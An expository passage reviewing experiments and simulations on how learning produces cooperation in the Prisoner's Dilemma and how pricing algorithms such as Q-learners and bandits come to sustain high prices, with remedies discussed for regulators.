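Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with a more conventional demand curve and fixed partners. Three of their six two-firm markets sustained the output that maximizes joint profit, and the other three settled near the Nash equilibrium. The median across all six lay between these levels, where hardly any individual market was. We would expect this split if luck decided which pairs colluded, but differences between the players could also explain it. None of the six four-firm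 markets became permanently collusive, though one came close around period 800 before returning to the Nash level. Chance coordination and deliberate reciprocity both become harder as a group grows, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

### Cooperation near the self-correcting equilibrium

In other experiments, people on a network played the Prisoner's Dilemma with several neighbours at once and had to make the same choice towards all of them. In the largest of these, people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were about equally likely to cooperate whatever their neighbours had done. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

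In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) asked which kind of learning could produce moody conditional cooperation. They simulated 1,000 players who started with this habit in varying strengths and revised it by different learning rules. The payoffs were 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, with an aspiration level of 0.5. This is a rescaled version of Macy and Flache's Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2.

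When simulated players chose better replies to their neighbours' last moves, cooperation died out. When they imitated each other, the result usually depended on the shape of the network, which had made no difference in the experiments. Only reinforcement learning gave results like those of the human players. Cooperation settled at about 30 per cent on every network, and the simulated players' habits converged on values similar to those estimated from the experiments.

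Cimini and Sánchez link this level of cooperation to the SCE, which is 37 per cent for a pair with these payoffs. The aspiration level of 0.5 per neighbour helps to explain why cooperation stays low. Defectors earn more than this if over a third of their neighbours cooperate, but cooperators need over two thirds. When 30 per cent cooperate, defectors are slightly disappointed on average and cooperators much more so.

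This is evidence for the trap in Macy and Flache's theory, but not for the escape from it. The simulated players had about ten neighbours each, so a lucky run of cooperation would have had to involve many players at once. The match with the experiments is also less exact than it looks, because the simulated result depends on an aspiration level that nobody measured. Cooperation was around 20 per cent when aspirations followed experience and around 50 per cent when they lay between R and T. Cimini and Sánchez could compare only averages, because the data on individuals were too noisy. Fowler's work on voting showed that a learning rule can reproduce a group average without reproducing how individuals behave.

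### Learning moves or learning strategies

Under the main rival explanation, people also learn from experience, but they learn to choose among whole strategies as well as single moves. Erev and Roth argued for this view in their 2001 study of learners of this kind, and they restate the problem that led them to it in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (2007). In one of Rapoport and Chammah's experiments, pairs played 300 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 10, 1, −1 and −10. Cooperation rose from about 30 per cent in the second block of 50 rounds to more than 50 per cent in the last, whereas simple learning models that leave out reciprocity predict a fall.

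Bush-Mosteller learners with an aspiration level of 0, the average of these payoffs, would eventually cooperate, but far later than Rapoport and Chammah's players did. The payoffs of 10 and −10 are so large that mutual cooperation gives a stimulus of only 0.1. With l = 0.5, a match closes 5 per cent of the distance to certain cooperation, and a mismatch halves the probability of cooperating. Climbing from the SCE, at 19 per cent, to 85 per cent takes 33 matches in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 40 million. The strongly reacting learners that Masuda and Nakamura simulated would cooperate much too soon, within a few rounds.

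Erev and Roth describe a thesis by Danieli that compared two versions of this experiment. When partners stayed together, they cooperated in 65 per cent of the last 50 rounds. When the computer reshuffled groups of four after every round, the figure was 15 per cent. Similarly, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) report in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that John Duffy and Jack Ochs found that cooperation grew with experience when partners stayed the same, but not when they were matched at random.

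Reciprocity predicts the drop in cooperation because reshuffling makes it hard to repay a partner for the last round. Stochastic collusion also predicts a drop, because a lucky run would then have to involve all four players. The levels of cooperation are more informative. The reshuffled groups ended close to the 19 per cent that the simple model predicts, but the fixed pairs cooperated much more than it predicts. Simple learning therefore describes people reasonably well only when reciprocity is difficult.

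Learning over strategies can explain the success of fixed pairs without assuming much foresight. Suppose that two players with Macy and Flache's payoffs each try one strategy for ten rounds before judging it. A player's total payoff is then:

| Player's strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 13 | 10 |

The choice between strategies is a Stag Hunt, although each round is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players no longer gain from greed, because defecting against tit-for-tat earns less than playing it too. Stag Hunt was also the game in which simulated learners locked in most easily. Both players still have to try tit-for-tat at the same time, so luck may matter in Erev and Roth's account as well. In their account, however, reciprocity protects cooperation once it has begun.

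Experience clearly affects how people play. Erev and Roth report that making payoffs more random slows learning even if the average payoffs stay the same, and that this can greatly reduce cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. These findings are hard to explain if players simply work out the best strategy in advance, but they fit equally well whether players learn moves or strategies.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

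The forced defection that would distinguish an SRE from cooperation under threat could also distinguish between these accounts, because they differ most in their predictions of what the defector does next.

| Rule that both players follow | Defector's next move | Victim's next move | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush-Mosteller with l = 0.5 | Cooperates with probability 0.5 | Cooperates with probability 0.5 | Depends on chance |
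| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defects | Defects | Both return to cooperation |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Defects | They take turns defecting |

When one player defects and the other cooperates, the cooperator becomes less cooperative under all three rules, so the defector's reaction is more useful for telling the rules apart. A defector who learns from payoffs becomes more likely to defect again, while a reciprocator goes back to cooperating because the partner cooperated.

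Macy studied win-stay, lose-shift, also called "Pavlov", in his own laboratory study, "PAVLOV and the Evolution of Cooperation: An Experimental Test" (1995). Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, classified 70 per cent of their human players as Pavlovian and 30 per cent as using something like a generous tit-for-tat. The Pavlovian players often departed from the rule by failing to return to cooperation after mutual defection. The label also describes only behaviour. A player who keeps defecting against a forgiving partner may be responding to a reward or may have worked out that the partner is easy to exploit.

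A programmed partner that always cooperates would provide another test. Kraines and Kraines (1993), in *Learning to cooperate with Pavlov*, note that Pavlov exploits such an altruist, whereas a player using tit-for-tat would cooperate with it. The network experiments come close to this comparison but don't clearly support either account. A defector surrounded by cooperators earns a lot, so reinforcement should make that player less likely to cooperate next time, while reciprocity should make cooperation more likely. Moody players who had just defected hardly responded to their neighbours.

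Hiding the partner's existence tests reciprocity more directly. Experiments on the minimal social situation do this, but players in that game have no temptation to defect. Hiding the partner in a true Prisoner's Dilemma would add that temptation. If people learn as Macy and Flache's fast learners do with A = 2, about two thirds of pairs should lock into mutual cooperation within 250 rounds when the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. If cooperation depends on reciprocity, it should be rare among players who think they are alone.

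A third test is to vary people's aspirations, which are central to stochastic collusion but not necessary for tit-for-tat. An experimenter could first give people an unrelated task that pays either about 2 or about 3.5 per round and then have them play this Prisoner's Dilemma. If the earlier pay sets their aspiration level, the group paid 3.5 should find the 3 from mutual cooperation disappointing and keep abandoning it. Reciprocators should cooperate after either task, because 3 is still better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. The difference might not last, since people who get used to lower pay would soon find 3 satisfactory again. Telling people that earlier players had earned 3.5 would be a worse way to raise their aspirations, because it would also reveal that exploiting a partner can pay.

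## Simulated pricing algorithms and learned retaliation

A forced defection is hard to arrange with people but easy with computer programs, because a researcher can override one program's choice and watch how the other responds. Economists have run this test on simulated pricing algorithms, which set prices for competing firms and learn from the profits. Many of these algorithms learn to keep prices high, and they often respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. If this response is a punishment, the algorithms are engaged in ordinary tacit collusion rather than stochastic collusion, but critics doubt that it is one.

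### Why price competition is a social dilemma

Two firms that sell the same product face a Prisoner's Dilemma if customers always buy from the cheaper one. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) simulates a simple market of this kind. Prices lie between 0 and 1, and production costs nothing. The cheaper firm sells 1 − p units at price p, and the other sells nothing. If the prices are equal, the firms share the sales. The table shows a firm's profit when both can charge either 1/2, the price that maximizes their joint profit, or 1/3.

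| | Rival charges 1/2 | Rival charges 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1/2 | 0.125 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Firm charges 1/3 | 0.222 (T) | 0.111 (P) |

Charging 1/2 counts as cooperating and charging 1/3 as defecting. Both greed and fear give a firm reason to defect, since it gains by undercutting a high price and loses all its customers if its rival undercuts. If firms had more prices to choose from, they would go below 1/3. A firm that answers 1/3 with 1/6 earns 0.139 instead of the 0.111 it would earn by matching, so in a single round competition pushes the price close to cost.

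Bush-Mosteller learners could sustain the higher price in the two-price game, but only with difficulty, because their aspiration level would have to lie between 0.111 and 0.125. The average of the four payoffs, 0.115, is just inside this range. With that aspiration level, each firm would charge the high price in only 11 per cent of rounds at the self-correcting equilibrium (SCE). Joint high prices would also reinforce themselves only weakly, because the profit they yield, 0.125, is barely above the aspiration level.

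### How Q-learning works

Most of the simulations use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise, such as the two prices in the last round, and a column for every price it can charge. Each entry, or Q-value, estimates the total profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. In this total, each round of delay multiplies a profit's value by the discount factor δ, which is between 0 and 1.

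Each round has four steps:

1. The program finds the row for the current situation.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q-value in that row, but sometimes picks a price at random.
3. It observes its profit and the new situation.
4. It updates the entry for the price it charged.

The update is

new Q-value = (1 − α) × old Q-value + α × (profit + δ × highest Q-value in the new situation)

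Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. All other entries stay the same, which makes Q-learning slow.

For example, suppose that δ is 0.95 and two firms have charged 1/2 for a long time. The Q-value of charging 1/2 again is 0.125/(1 − 0.95), or 2.5. One firm then cuts its price to 1/3 and earns 0.222. If the highest Q-value in the situation after the cut is 2.2, the cut is worth 0.222 + 0.95 × 2.2, or 2.31, and the firm learns not to undercut. If that Q-value is 2.45, the cut is worth 2.55, and the firm learns to undercut. The result depends on how the rival responds to the cut, because a low price from the rival makes the next situation less valuable.

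The random choices in the second step, known as exploration, let a program learn about prices it would otherwise never try. Programs usually explore less as time passes. In the main experiment of *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), the probability of a random choice in round t is e^(−0.000004t), which is 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and 2 per cent after a million.

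A Q-learner compares the values of its prices with each other, whereas a Bush-Mosteller learner compares its profit with an aspiration level. A Q-learner will therefore abandon a profitable price once it has learned that another would bring more profit. It also keeps separate values for different past prices, so it can learn to charge one price after its rival has kept prices high and another after a price cut.

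### The founding simulations

The first of three influential simulations was Waltman and Kaymak's (2008) *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*. Like the students in the Cournot experiment, its firms chose how much to produce rather than what price to charge. The market price was 40 minus total output, and each unit cost 4 to make. Two firms would earn a combined 288 in the Nash equilibrium and 324 if they acted together as a monopolist. Simulated pairs that remembered the last round and valued future profits earned 318 on average.

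A common way to report such results is the profit gain, which measures how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

It is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. For these pairs it was 0.83.

Other results from the same simulations cast doubt on retaliation as the explanation. Firms that remembered the last round but gave no weight to future profits still earned 314, and firms without any memory did about as well. The threat of future losses cannot deter a firm that ignores the future. Calvano and colleagues suspected that such firms had failed to learn that producing more would raise their profits. They argued that high prices alone do not prove collusion, and that researchers need to examine the strategies behind them.

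In the simulated market, two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 per unit to make, and customers can switch between them or buy neither. The Nash price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each firm's pricing program chooses among 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembers both firms' prices from the last round. Each program therefore learns 3,375 Q-values, one for each price in each of 225 situations. A simulation stops when neither program has changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

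Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 0.85 in their main experiment, and average gains between 0.7 and 0.9 when they varied the learning rate and how fast exploration declined. In half of the sessions, each program was playing a best reply to the other's strategy, at least in the situations that occurred. Programs that weren't playing a best reply usually earned only slightly less than they could have.

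Klein had the firms take turns setting prices, reasoning that competing programs are unlikely to update their prices at the same moment. On its turn, a firm sees only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of these reached the monopoly price.

| | Waltman and Kaymak's output game | Simultaneous pricing (2020) | Pricing in turns (2021) |
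|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | Whole quantities from 0 to 40 | 15 prices | 7 prices |
| Memory | Own output and rivals' total output in the last round | Both prices in the last round | Rival's current price |
| Rounds | 1 million | About 400,000 to several million | 500,000 |
| Runs per setting | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Profit gain | 0.83 | 0.85 | Full gain in 24% of runs |
| Runs ending in a Nash equilibrium | Not tested | 51% | 67% |

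### Forcing a price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of pricing programs that had finished learning and forced one program in each pair to cut its price for a single round. They chose the cut that would bring the largest immediate profit. Both programs then returned to the strategies they had learned.

After one firm cut its price, its rival did the same in the next round, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the firm that cut first earned less total profit than it would have without the cut. Grim-trigger strategies, which perform badly when firms make random moves, did not appear.

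Smaller cuts also brought a strong response. If a pair had settled on 1.78, for example, the rival responded to any cut by lowering its price to about 1.54. After a small cut, the program that made it also lowered its price further, to roughly the same level. Calvano and colleagues see this as evidence of punishment, because a system that merely drifted back to its usual prices after a disturbance would not be expected to move further away from them first.

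Klein ran the same test on the 241 pairs that had reached the monopoly price. A price cut set off a price war in which the firm that made the cut lost more than it had gained, and the monopoly price returned after a few rounds. The average price across all pairs rose gradually, but within each pair the price jumped back in one step.

In the forced-deviation test, the rival's strategy stays the same. It already specifies a low price after a cut, so the rival lowers its price. The program that made the cut loses money from it and returns to the high price. A Bush-Mosteller pair would respond differently, because a defection changes both learners' habits and makes the defector more likely to defect again.

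If the low prices that follow a price cut actually deter such cuts, the algorithms are colluding in the ordinary sense of repeated-game theory, even though no programmer designed the collusion. Stochastic collusion, by contrast, doesn't require a deterrent.

Taking away the conditions for retaliation lowered prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. When δ fell from 0.95 to 0.35, making future losses matter much less, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could come from rounding the Nash price up to the nearest available price. Programs without memory also earned little more than the competitive profit. These results conflict with the earlier output game, where short-sighted and forgetful firms earned high profits. Differences in exploration may explain the conflict, since Banchio and Mantegazza show in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* that learners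 without memory can cooperate when errors in their estimates become linked.

Chance still affects which pricing pattern a pair finds. Although the two firms in the main experiment were identical, they settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions. In the others they charged different prices or moved through a cycle of prices. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had learned with different partners, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2 before the new pairs adapted. A pricing pair's success depends on its history, as does a Bush-Mosteller pair's escape from the SCE. A lucky history explains only how the pair found its high prices, which would last because undercutting them is unprofitable.

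### Punishment or a leftover of training

The forced-deviation test shows that a price cut leads to low prices, but not why the programs learned to respond that way. The low prices might be left over from early training, when both programs chose mostly at random and a fairly low price was profitable. Later, the programs spend most of their time at their settled prices and rarely update the Q-values for other situations. A forced cut returns them to one of those situations, where a leftover low price could look like a punishment.

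Some of the results fit this explanation well. In a session that Calvano and colleagues examined in detail, prices fell and then climbed back from every starting point other than the settled prices. This included cases where both firms had departed from those prices and cases where prices had gone up, although a deterrent only needs to respond to price cuts. The size of the response is also suggestive. With their demand function, the best one-round reply to a rival charging 1.70, the middle of the price range, is about 1.57, close to the 1.54 that programs charge as a "punishment" after settling on 1.78.

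Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, whose article title refers to "seemingly collusive outcomes", studied Q-learners in a market modelled on energy storage, where firms buy and sell from an inventory. According to Klein, the programs again learned strategies that sustained high prices, and regulators could partly prevent this by splitting decisions among more agents or adding an agent that works for consumers. A later article by Abada, Lambin and a colleague is titled "Collusion by mistake".

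Supporters of the punishment account can fairly reply that a firm that undercuts will lose money whether its rival's low price is a deliberate threat or an old habit, so the effect on incentives is the same. Calvano and colleagues also found that settings with harsher responses had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. This would be expected if the responses support the high prices, although settings that allow more learning could independently increase both harshness and profits.

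Forcing one program to raise its price would be a more informative test than forcing another cut. Responding to an increase with a lower price does nothing to deter undercutting, but a poorly trained program that reverts to earlier behavior might respond that way to any unexpected price. Calvano and colleagues and Klein both suggest that competition authorities could test firms' real pricing algorithms, which they cannot do with managers' minds. If authorities test only price cuts, they will be unable to distinguish a learned threat from poor training.

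### Training time and sensitivity to the set-up

The most practical objection is that these programs take too long to learn. A typical training run in Calvano and colleagues' simulations lasts 850,000 rounds, which would take eight years at one price change every five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's own objective.

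At a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a profit 100 rounds away counts for only 0.6 per cent of the same profit today, and one 850,000 rounds away counts for practically nothing. A firm that discounted future profits this heavily would not accept a long and costly period of experiments to reach collusion at the end. If δ reflected only an interest rate of about 5 per cent a year, each round would last a year. Firms that change prices every few minutes should have a δ much closer to 1, but Klein found that learning broke down when δ was too close to 1.

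Firms could avoid part of the wait by first training their programs in a simulated market. The re-pairing experiment partly supports this idea, because the new pairs finished learning in less than a tenth of the original time. But they began with low profits, so collusion learned in simulation does not simply carry over to the real market. Calvano and colleagues add that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that there are faster algorithms, which update many related entries at once.

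The results also depend on how similar the competitors are. *Artificial Collusion* objects that the simulations commit competitors to the same Q-learning algorithm. In real markets, a firm may replace its software at any time, and its rivals may use a different algorithm. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of mixing types of algorithm is an open question.

Their results are fairly robust within a single type of algorithm. The profit gain was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, and it stayed at 0.7 when two firms could each choose from 100 prices. Random entry and exit by a competitor had a larger effect. The gain fell below 0.6, fewer than 10 per cent of sessions ended in equilibrium, and price cuts were often profitable.

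In Klein's market, adding prices changed the kind of outcome. With 25 prices instead of seven, hardly any runs ended in a Nash equilibrium. The firms usually undercut each other step by step until one of them raised its price sharply and the cycle began again. The same firm made the increase every time and earned less than its rival, which could wait for it. Average profits were still above the competitive level, but the firm that kept restarting the cycle could have done better with another strategy. These high prices therefore do not fit the usual account of collusion, in which no firm can gain by deviating. (Petrol prices in some real markets follow a similar cycle.)

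An average over many runs can hide differences between them. Siegieda (2026) criticizes simulation studies for this in *Convergence to Multiple Price Equilibria in Algorithmic Collusion*, and uses Klein's framework to examine the separate prices, cycles and collusive regimes that make up the averages. If identical programs can reach several stable outcomes, a regulator needs to know how often each occurs.

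### Theory and newer algorithms

Simulations cannot show whether collusion would last indefinitely or whether it depends on the settings a researcher tried. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) approaches the problem mathematically. It analyses actor-critic algorithms, which store both a strategy and a set of estimated values, and gradually adjust the strategy towards actions with higher estimated values. Unlike basic Q-learners, these algorithms can choose any price or quantity within a range.

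The learning steps shrink over time, so the algorithms follow an average path, as the original Roth-Erev learners do. Possnig shows that the strategies they settle on are repeated-game equilibria that attract this path. Collusion cannot last if one firm could profit by deviating. This rules out Macy and Flache's stochastic collusion in the long run, because two players who both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2 are not playing best replies.

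Whether the algorithms collude depends on what they keep track of. In a Cournot market where they observe only the last price, they can learn to repeat the competitive Nash equilibrium if the profit function meets certain conditions. Possnig constructs a richer signal with which they will never learn that equilibrium but may learn to collude. In one of the signal's two states, both firms restrict output and earn high profits. In the other, both produce a lot, which punishes earlier deviations. A programmer who decides what data an algorithm receives may therefore unintentionally influence whether it colludes.

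These results confirm that collusion through retaliation can be a stable end point of learning, but they do not show that Calvano and colleagues' programs had reached such a point. They also assume that each algorithm's estimates of future profit become accurate over time, which is false if the explanation based on leftover habits is right. Like the theorem that Bush-Mosteller pairs eventually cooperate, they concern the long run, so they do not resolve the objection about training time.

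*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) tests an algorithm that learns to model how the other agents behave, and reports that slightly more complex algorithms can overcome common criticisms of algorithmic collusion. A program that can predict its rival's response does not have to learn the effect of every price cut by trying it in every situation. However, such a program is less like the learners in Macy and Flache's theory, which learn without any information that a rival exists.

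Pricing agents built on large language models can reach high prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of trial and error. Their training text can include explanations of price wars and of why rivals match a cut, so they can reason about how a rival is likely to respond. The objection about training time is therefore much weaker for these agents, but high prices among them would not be evidence of stochastic collusion, because they can foresee retaliation. Their strategies are also harder to inspect. A researcher can read a Q-learner's response to every past price from its table, but has to test a language model one situation at a time, and its answers may change with the wording of its instructions.

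## Simulated pricing algorithms that keep prices high without retaliation

A program that keeps no record of past prices cannot punish a price cut because it cannot detect one. Yet Waltman and Kaymak's simulated firms earned about as much without memory as with it, and researchers have since built several other models in which programs that cannot retaliate reach high prices. Stochastic collusion is an obvious candidate to explain these results, since its learners also use only their own payoffs. It fits some of the models much better than others, mainly because they differ in how much the programs depend on chance to reach high prices.

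### Spontaneous coupling

Banchio and Mantegazza studied Q-learners that store a single value for each price and never see what the rival charges. In one of their markets, two firms with no costs each charge either 2 or 0.5. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, and total demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts earns 1.25 and leaves its rival with nothing, so the low price earns more whatever the rival does.

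The table shows a short price war between two firms, A and B, in this market. The starting values are invented, the learning rate is 0.05, and the programs give no weight to future profit. Each program charges the price to which it assigns the higher value, except in round 1, when A tries the low price at random.

| Round | A charges | B charges | A's values afterwards (high price, low price) | B's values afterwards (high price, low price) |
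|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.950, 0.930 | 0.950, 0.930 |
| 1 | Low | High | 0.950, 0.946 | 0.903, 0.930 |
| 2 | High | Low | 0.903, 0.946 | 0.903, 0.946 |
| 3 | Low | Low | 0.903, 0.930 | 0.903, 0.930 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 0.903, 0.915 | 0.903, 0.915 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 0.903, 0.900 | 0.903, 0.900 |
| 6 | High | High | 0.907, 0.900 | 0.907, 0.900 |

When A randomly cuts its price, B loses its whole profit for the round. The value B assigns to the high price falls enough that B switches to the low price, and B's low price then does the same to A. From round 3 both firms earn only 0.625, so the value they assign to the low price falls until both return to the high price in the same round.

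Each program's estimate of what the high price earns stays the same during the price war because neither program charges that price, so neither learns that the high price would earn nothing against a rival charging 0.5. The programs have mostly learned what each price earns when both charge it, and by that comparison the high price earns more. Banchio and Mantegazza call the link between the two programs' estimates spontaneous coupling.

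"Stochastic Collusion" simulates a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each have 2 dollars and can put them into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and split equally. Defecting earns a player 2 − g dollars more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (greed) or defects (fear), so a larger g makes defection less tempting. For each of 11 values of g, 100 pairs played 100,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.05 and random choices in 10 per cent of rounds. When g was low, the pairs settled on mutual defection. At higher values, they moved in irregular cycles and spent most of their time cooperating.

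Frequent random choices prevent coupling, because they show each player how an action does when the other player chooses differently. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, cooperative cycles are possible only if the share of random choices is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This limit is 18 per cent for g = 1.2, 42 per cent for g = 1.5 and 67 per cent for g = 1.8. At g = 1.5 the game is Macy and Flache's Prisoner's Dilemma on a different scale. Programmers usually set the share at 10 per cent or less, so coupling could easily occur at those settings.

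Below the limit, some starting values still lead to mutual defection. The proof also assumes that both players start with the same values. If the starting values differ, the equations behave chaotically, although simulations show similar cycles.

The formula describes the average path of slow learners, and coupling differs most from stochastic collusion in the role that path plays. Bush-Mosteller learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2 need a lucky run to escape their average path, whereas coupled Q-learners can reach cooperation by following theirs. The Q-learners' moves often match, mainly because a player whose rival defects soon finds cooperating unprofitable and defects too.

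Coupling therefore does not require two players to happen to make the same choice from a very small set. In another simulation, two advertisers chose which of three search keywords to bid on, which gave each of them eight possible combinations. Each advertiser had one keyword that suited its own brand. Bidding on all three was the best response to anything the rival did, but in 18 of 50 runs neither advertiser bid on the other's brand keyword. This raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

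### Changing what the programs update

Banchio and Mantegazza attribute coupling to the programs learning about some actions faster than others. A program updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so its estimate for the other price goes out of date. Unequal updating also caused the long but temporary cooperation that Goll and colleagues found.

The remedy is to update the estimated value of every price equally fast. If firms A and B also calculated, after each round, what the other price would have earned, their estimate for the high price would fall from 0.903 to 0.774 during the three rounds of joint low prices, and they would have no reason to return to it. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that a program with equal updating learns the low price whenever that price is always the better reply and all the firms keep trying every price occasionally. This holds whatever algorithm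 its rival uses.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had already seen this effect in simulations. In their simulated market, as Banchio and Mantegazza describe it, two firms with a unit cost of 2 chose among 100 prices up to 10, and customers bought from the cheaper firm. Programs that updated only the price they had charged ended up with prices above the competitive level, while those that updated all 100 prices after each round ended up with competitive prices. In the later theory, this happens because firms that update all prices equally can learn only the two Nash prices, 2.03 and 2.13.

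A program can also learn about each price at the same rate without calculating what other prices would have earned. It can divide each learning step by the probability of the price it chose, so the steps for a price it charges in 5 per cent of rounds are 19 times as large as those for a price it charges in 95 per cent.

A seller may not have the information about demand and the rival's price needed to calculate the missing profits, but a marketplace could provide it. For example, Google tells bidders in its display-advertising auctions the minimum bid that would have won. Banchio and Mantegazza advise giving bidders only what they need for the calculation, since more detail about rivals could help them collude in other ways.

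Sellers have little reason to want this remedy. If both programs in the two-price market choose at random in 10 per cent of rounds, each firm earns about 0.96 per round when both otherwise charge the high price and 0.63 when both otherwise charge the low one. A firm that repaired only its own program would gain at first by undercutting its rival, but the rival's program would soon learn to charge the low price too, and both would then stay at that price.

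### Averages and programs that move in step

In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied even simpler programs called multi-armed bandits. A bandit values each action at the average payoff that action has brought so far. Two bandits play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither has information that the other exists.

Whether a bandit comes to prefer cooperation depends on what Douglas and colleagues call an action's synchronicity, which is how often the other player also took the action when a player took it. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation earns an average of 3 times its synchronicity, and defection earns 4 minus 3 times its synchronicity. Cooperation looks better if the two synchronicities add up to more than 4/3, but they add up to only 1 if the players choose independently. Douglas and colleagues proved that, for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs,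 cooperation can look better to both players only if their choices are positively correlated.

For cooperation to look better than defection, players must match on defection as well as cooperation. Suppose that two players have matched in ten rounds and that each has exploited the other once. If all ten matches were mutual cooperation, each player's only defection earned 4, so defection looks better. If five were mutual cooperation and five mutual defection, cooperation has earned 2.5 on average and defection 1.5. Mutual defection helps here by correcting the players' overestimate of defection. It also moves Macy and Flache's learners towards cooperation, but because its payoff falls below their aspiration level.

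The long-run result depends on how the programs explore.

| How both programs explore | Do they learn to cooperate? |
|---|---|
| They choose at random in a constant share of rounds | Never |
| They choose at random for a fixed period, then keep to the better action | Sometimes |
| They choose at random less and less often | Sometimes |
| They follow the same rule with no randomness | Always |

The programs that explore for a fixed period come closest to stochastic collusion. If two of them explore for a single round, there is a 25 per cent chance that both cooperate. If they do, they cooperate forever, because neither has ever gained from defecting. Longer exploration makes this less likely. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an approximation by Douglas and colleagues implies that the chance of cooperation halves with about every 12 extra rounds of exploration.

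When random choices fade slowly, more exploration does not necessarily reduce cooperation. At first, both programs defect more often than they cooperate, which lowers their estimated payoff from defection towards P. When one program cooperates, the other also cooperates about a quarter of the time. If S is 0, they therefore tend to end up cooperating when R is more than four times P. Simulations of 10,000 rounds, with 30 runs for each combination of payoffs, roughly confirmed this rule. In Macy and Flache's game, R is only three times P, so such programs would usually end up defecting.

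Two identical programs without randomness make the same choice when they have the same history. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the programs learn to cooperate because cooperation pays more, not by luck. Douglas and colleagues also tested a popular rule of this kind, the upper confidence bound, which gives a bonus to actions the program has seldom tried. When the two programs weighted this bonus differently, 41 per cent of 73,000 simulated pairs still learned to cooperate. When one program started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 per cent of 71,000 pairs did. Competitors that buy the same software from one supplier could end up with high prices even if the supplier never intended it.

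Random demand weakens this effect. In a market with 100 prices, identical programs using the upper confidence bound learned to charge the maximum price when demand had no random element. When demand had a random element, they generally charged less than programs that explored for a fixed period.

The result for constant random choices seems to contradict spontaneous coupling, which occurs among Q-learners that explore in the same way. Douglas and colleagues say their findings on exploration challenge those of Banchio and Mantegazza. The results probably differ because the programs weigh new payoffs differently. A Q-learner gives each new payoff the same weight, so its estimate for a rarely tried price updates slowly. A bandit keeps a plain average for each price, so a new payoff counts for more when the price has been tried less often. Over a long period, the bandit's two averages update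 at about the same rate, which is close to the equal updating that removes coupling.

### High prices that come and go

Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, gave their simulated firms more information but no way to use it to punish a rival. Each firm sees its rival's past prices and maximizes only its current profit. A firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells 1 − p + 0.7r units. The Nash price is 0.77, and the price that maximizes joint profit is 1.67.

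Each firm uses two models to predict its rival's price. One treats that price as a constant, while the other fits a straight line to past data and allows the rival's price to move with the firm's own. The firm charges a weighted average of the prices the two models recommend, with more weight on the model that has earned more. Small, independent random shocks also affect both prices.

High prices begin by chance. Most of the time the two prices are unrelated, so the fitted line is flat and both firms charge about 0.77. Occasionally the shocks push both prices in the same direction several times in a row, and each firm concludes that its rival tends to follow it. If the slope of the line rises to 0.2, for example, the best price under the linear model is 0.83. Both firms raise their prices at about the same time, which looks like strong evidence that each follows the other. The estimated slope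 approaches 1, and prices climb to nearly 1.67 within a few periods.

Prices then stop rising. The independent shocks again account for most of the variation, so the apparent link between the prices weakens. One firm makes a large cut, and the other later undercuts it. Prices gradually return to 0.77 and stay there until the next coincidence.

In simulations of 10,000 periods, firms that used only the constant model had no such episodes and earned an average profit of 0.59. The episodes raised average profits to 0.68, a profit gain of about 0.36. Since firms earned more with the linear model, they came to rely on it almost entirely.

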